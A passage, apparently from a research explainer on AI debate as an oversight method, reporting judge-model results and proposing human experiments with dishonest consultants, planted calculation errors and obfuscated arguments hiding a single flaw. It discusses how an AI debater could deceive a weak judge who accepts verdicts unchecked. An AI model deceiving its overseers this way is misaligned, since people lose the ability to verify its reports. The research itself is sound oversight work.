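| gpt-oss-20B | Only in mathematics | 90.3% | 56.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | No | 77.5% | 52.2% |

Recall fell most for Qwen3.5-35B, the judge that gained from debate in both subjects. Part of the fall is expected, because critics make more mistakes on harder problems. But Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that judges may mostly have been accepting the critic's verdict without checking it. Such a judge scores well as long as the critic is usually right, but would also accept the verdict of a critic who lies.

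The critics in this experiment were free to agree with the solution, so they had no reason to lie. A commenter objected that the setup was therefore not adversarial debate. The results are better evidence of whether a weak judge can use honest criticism than of whether it can resist deception.

The weakest judges sometimes did worse when they saw more argument. Elasky and colleagues measured performance with macro-F1, a score from 0 to 1 that gives equal weight to recognizing right and wrong solutions. Removing the rebuttals hardly affected capable judges, but it raised Qwen3-4B's score in mathematics from 0.575 to 0.625, the same score it got when it saw only the proposed solution. The judge gpt-oss-20B scored 0.746 with a full debate and 0.682 with consultancy, which counts as a success for debate, but it scored 0.750 with the solution alone.

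A weak judge may need a different kind of discussion. In a method called disagreement resolution, two models work together to find the exact point on which they disagree, instead of defending fixed positions. Researchers reported in 2026 that model judges chose correctly 62.1% of the time with this method and 49.2% with standard debate. OpenAI's narrowing rounds had a similar aim, though the debaters remained opponents.

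### What a test with people would need

A test with people should start by finding judges who reason carefully but don't know the subject. Barnes and Christiano accepted only people who got all five critical reasoning questions right and at least one easy physics problem wrong. Researchers should also give each debate question to similar people with unlimited time and no debaters. If most of them solve it, as one judge did in the code pilots, the question doesn't require a skill the judges lack.

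Researchers should also test the dishonest experts. If judges easily see through a lone dishonest consultant, there are few errors for debate to correct, and the researchers should improve the consultant before comparing consultancy with debate. The questions need clear answers so debaters do not spend their time arguing over the wording. OpenAI's team used a "question-definer", who explained what a problem meant without seeing the debate or knowing the answer.

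Researchers could test whether judges check claims or just trust them by inserting a calculation error into some transcripts, sometimes on the honest side and sometimes on the dishonest side. Judges who check should notice the error on either side. Researchers could also give the same transcripts to complete beginners and to people with a year or two of training, to see whether human judges, too, need a minimum level of skill before debate helps them.

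Obfuscated arguments need a separate experiment. Researchers could write pairs of long arguments, one sound and one with a single hidden flaw, and ask independent experts to look for the flaw. If the experts can't find it, the researchers could then measure how confident judges become after a debate.

Such experiments would need to be much larger than the code pilots. They would need about 260 judgments in each format to have an 80% chance of detecting a ten-point difference between debate and consultancy, like the one in the story experiments.
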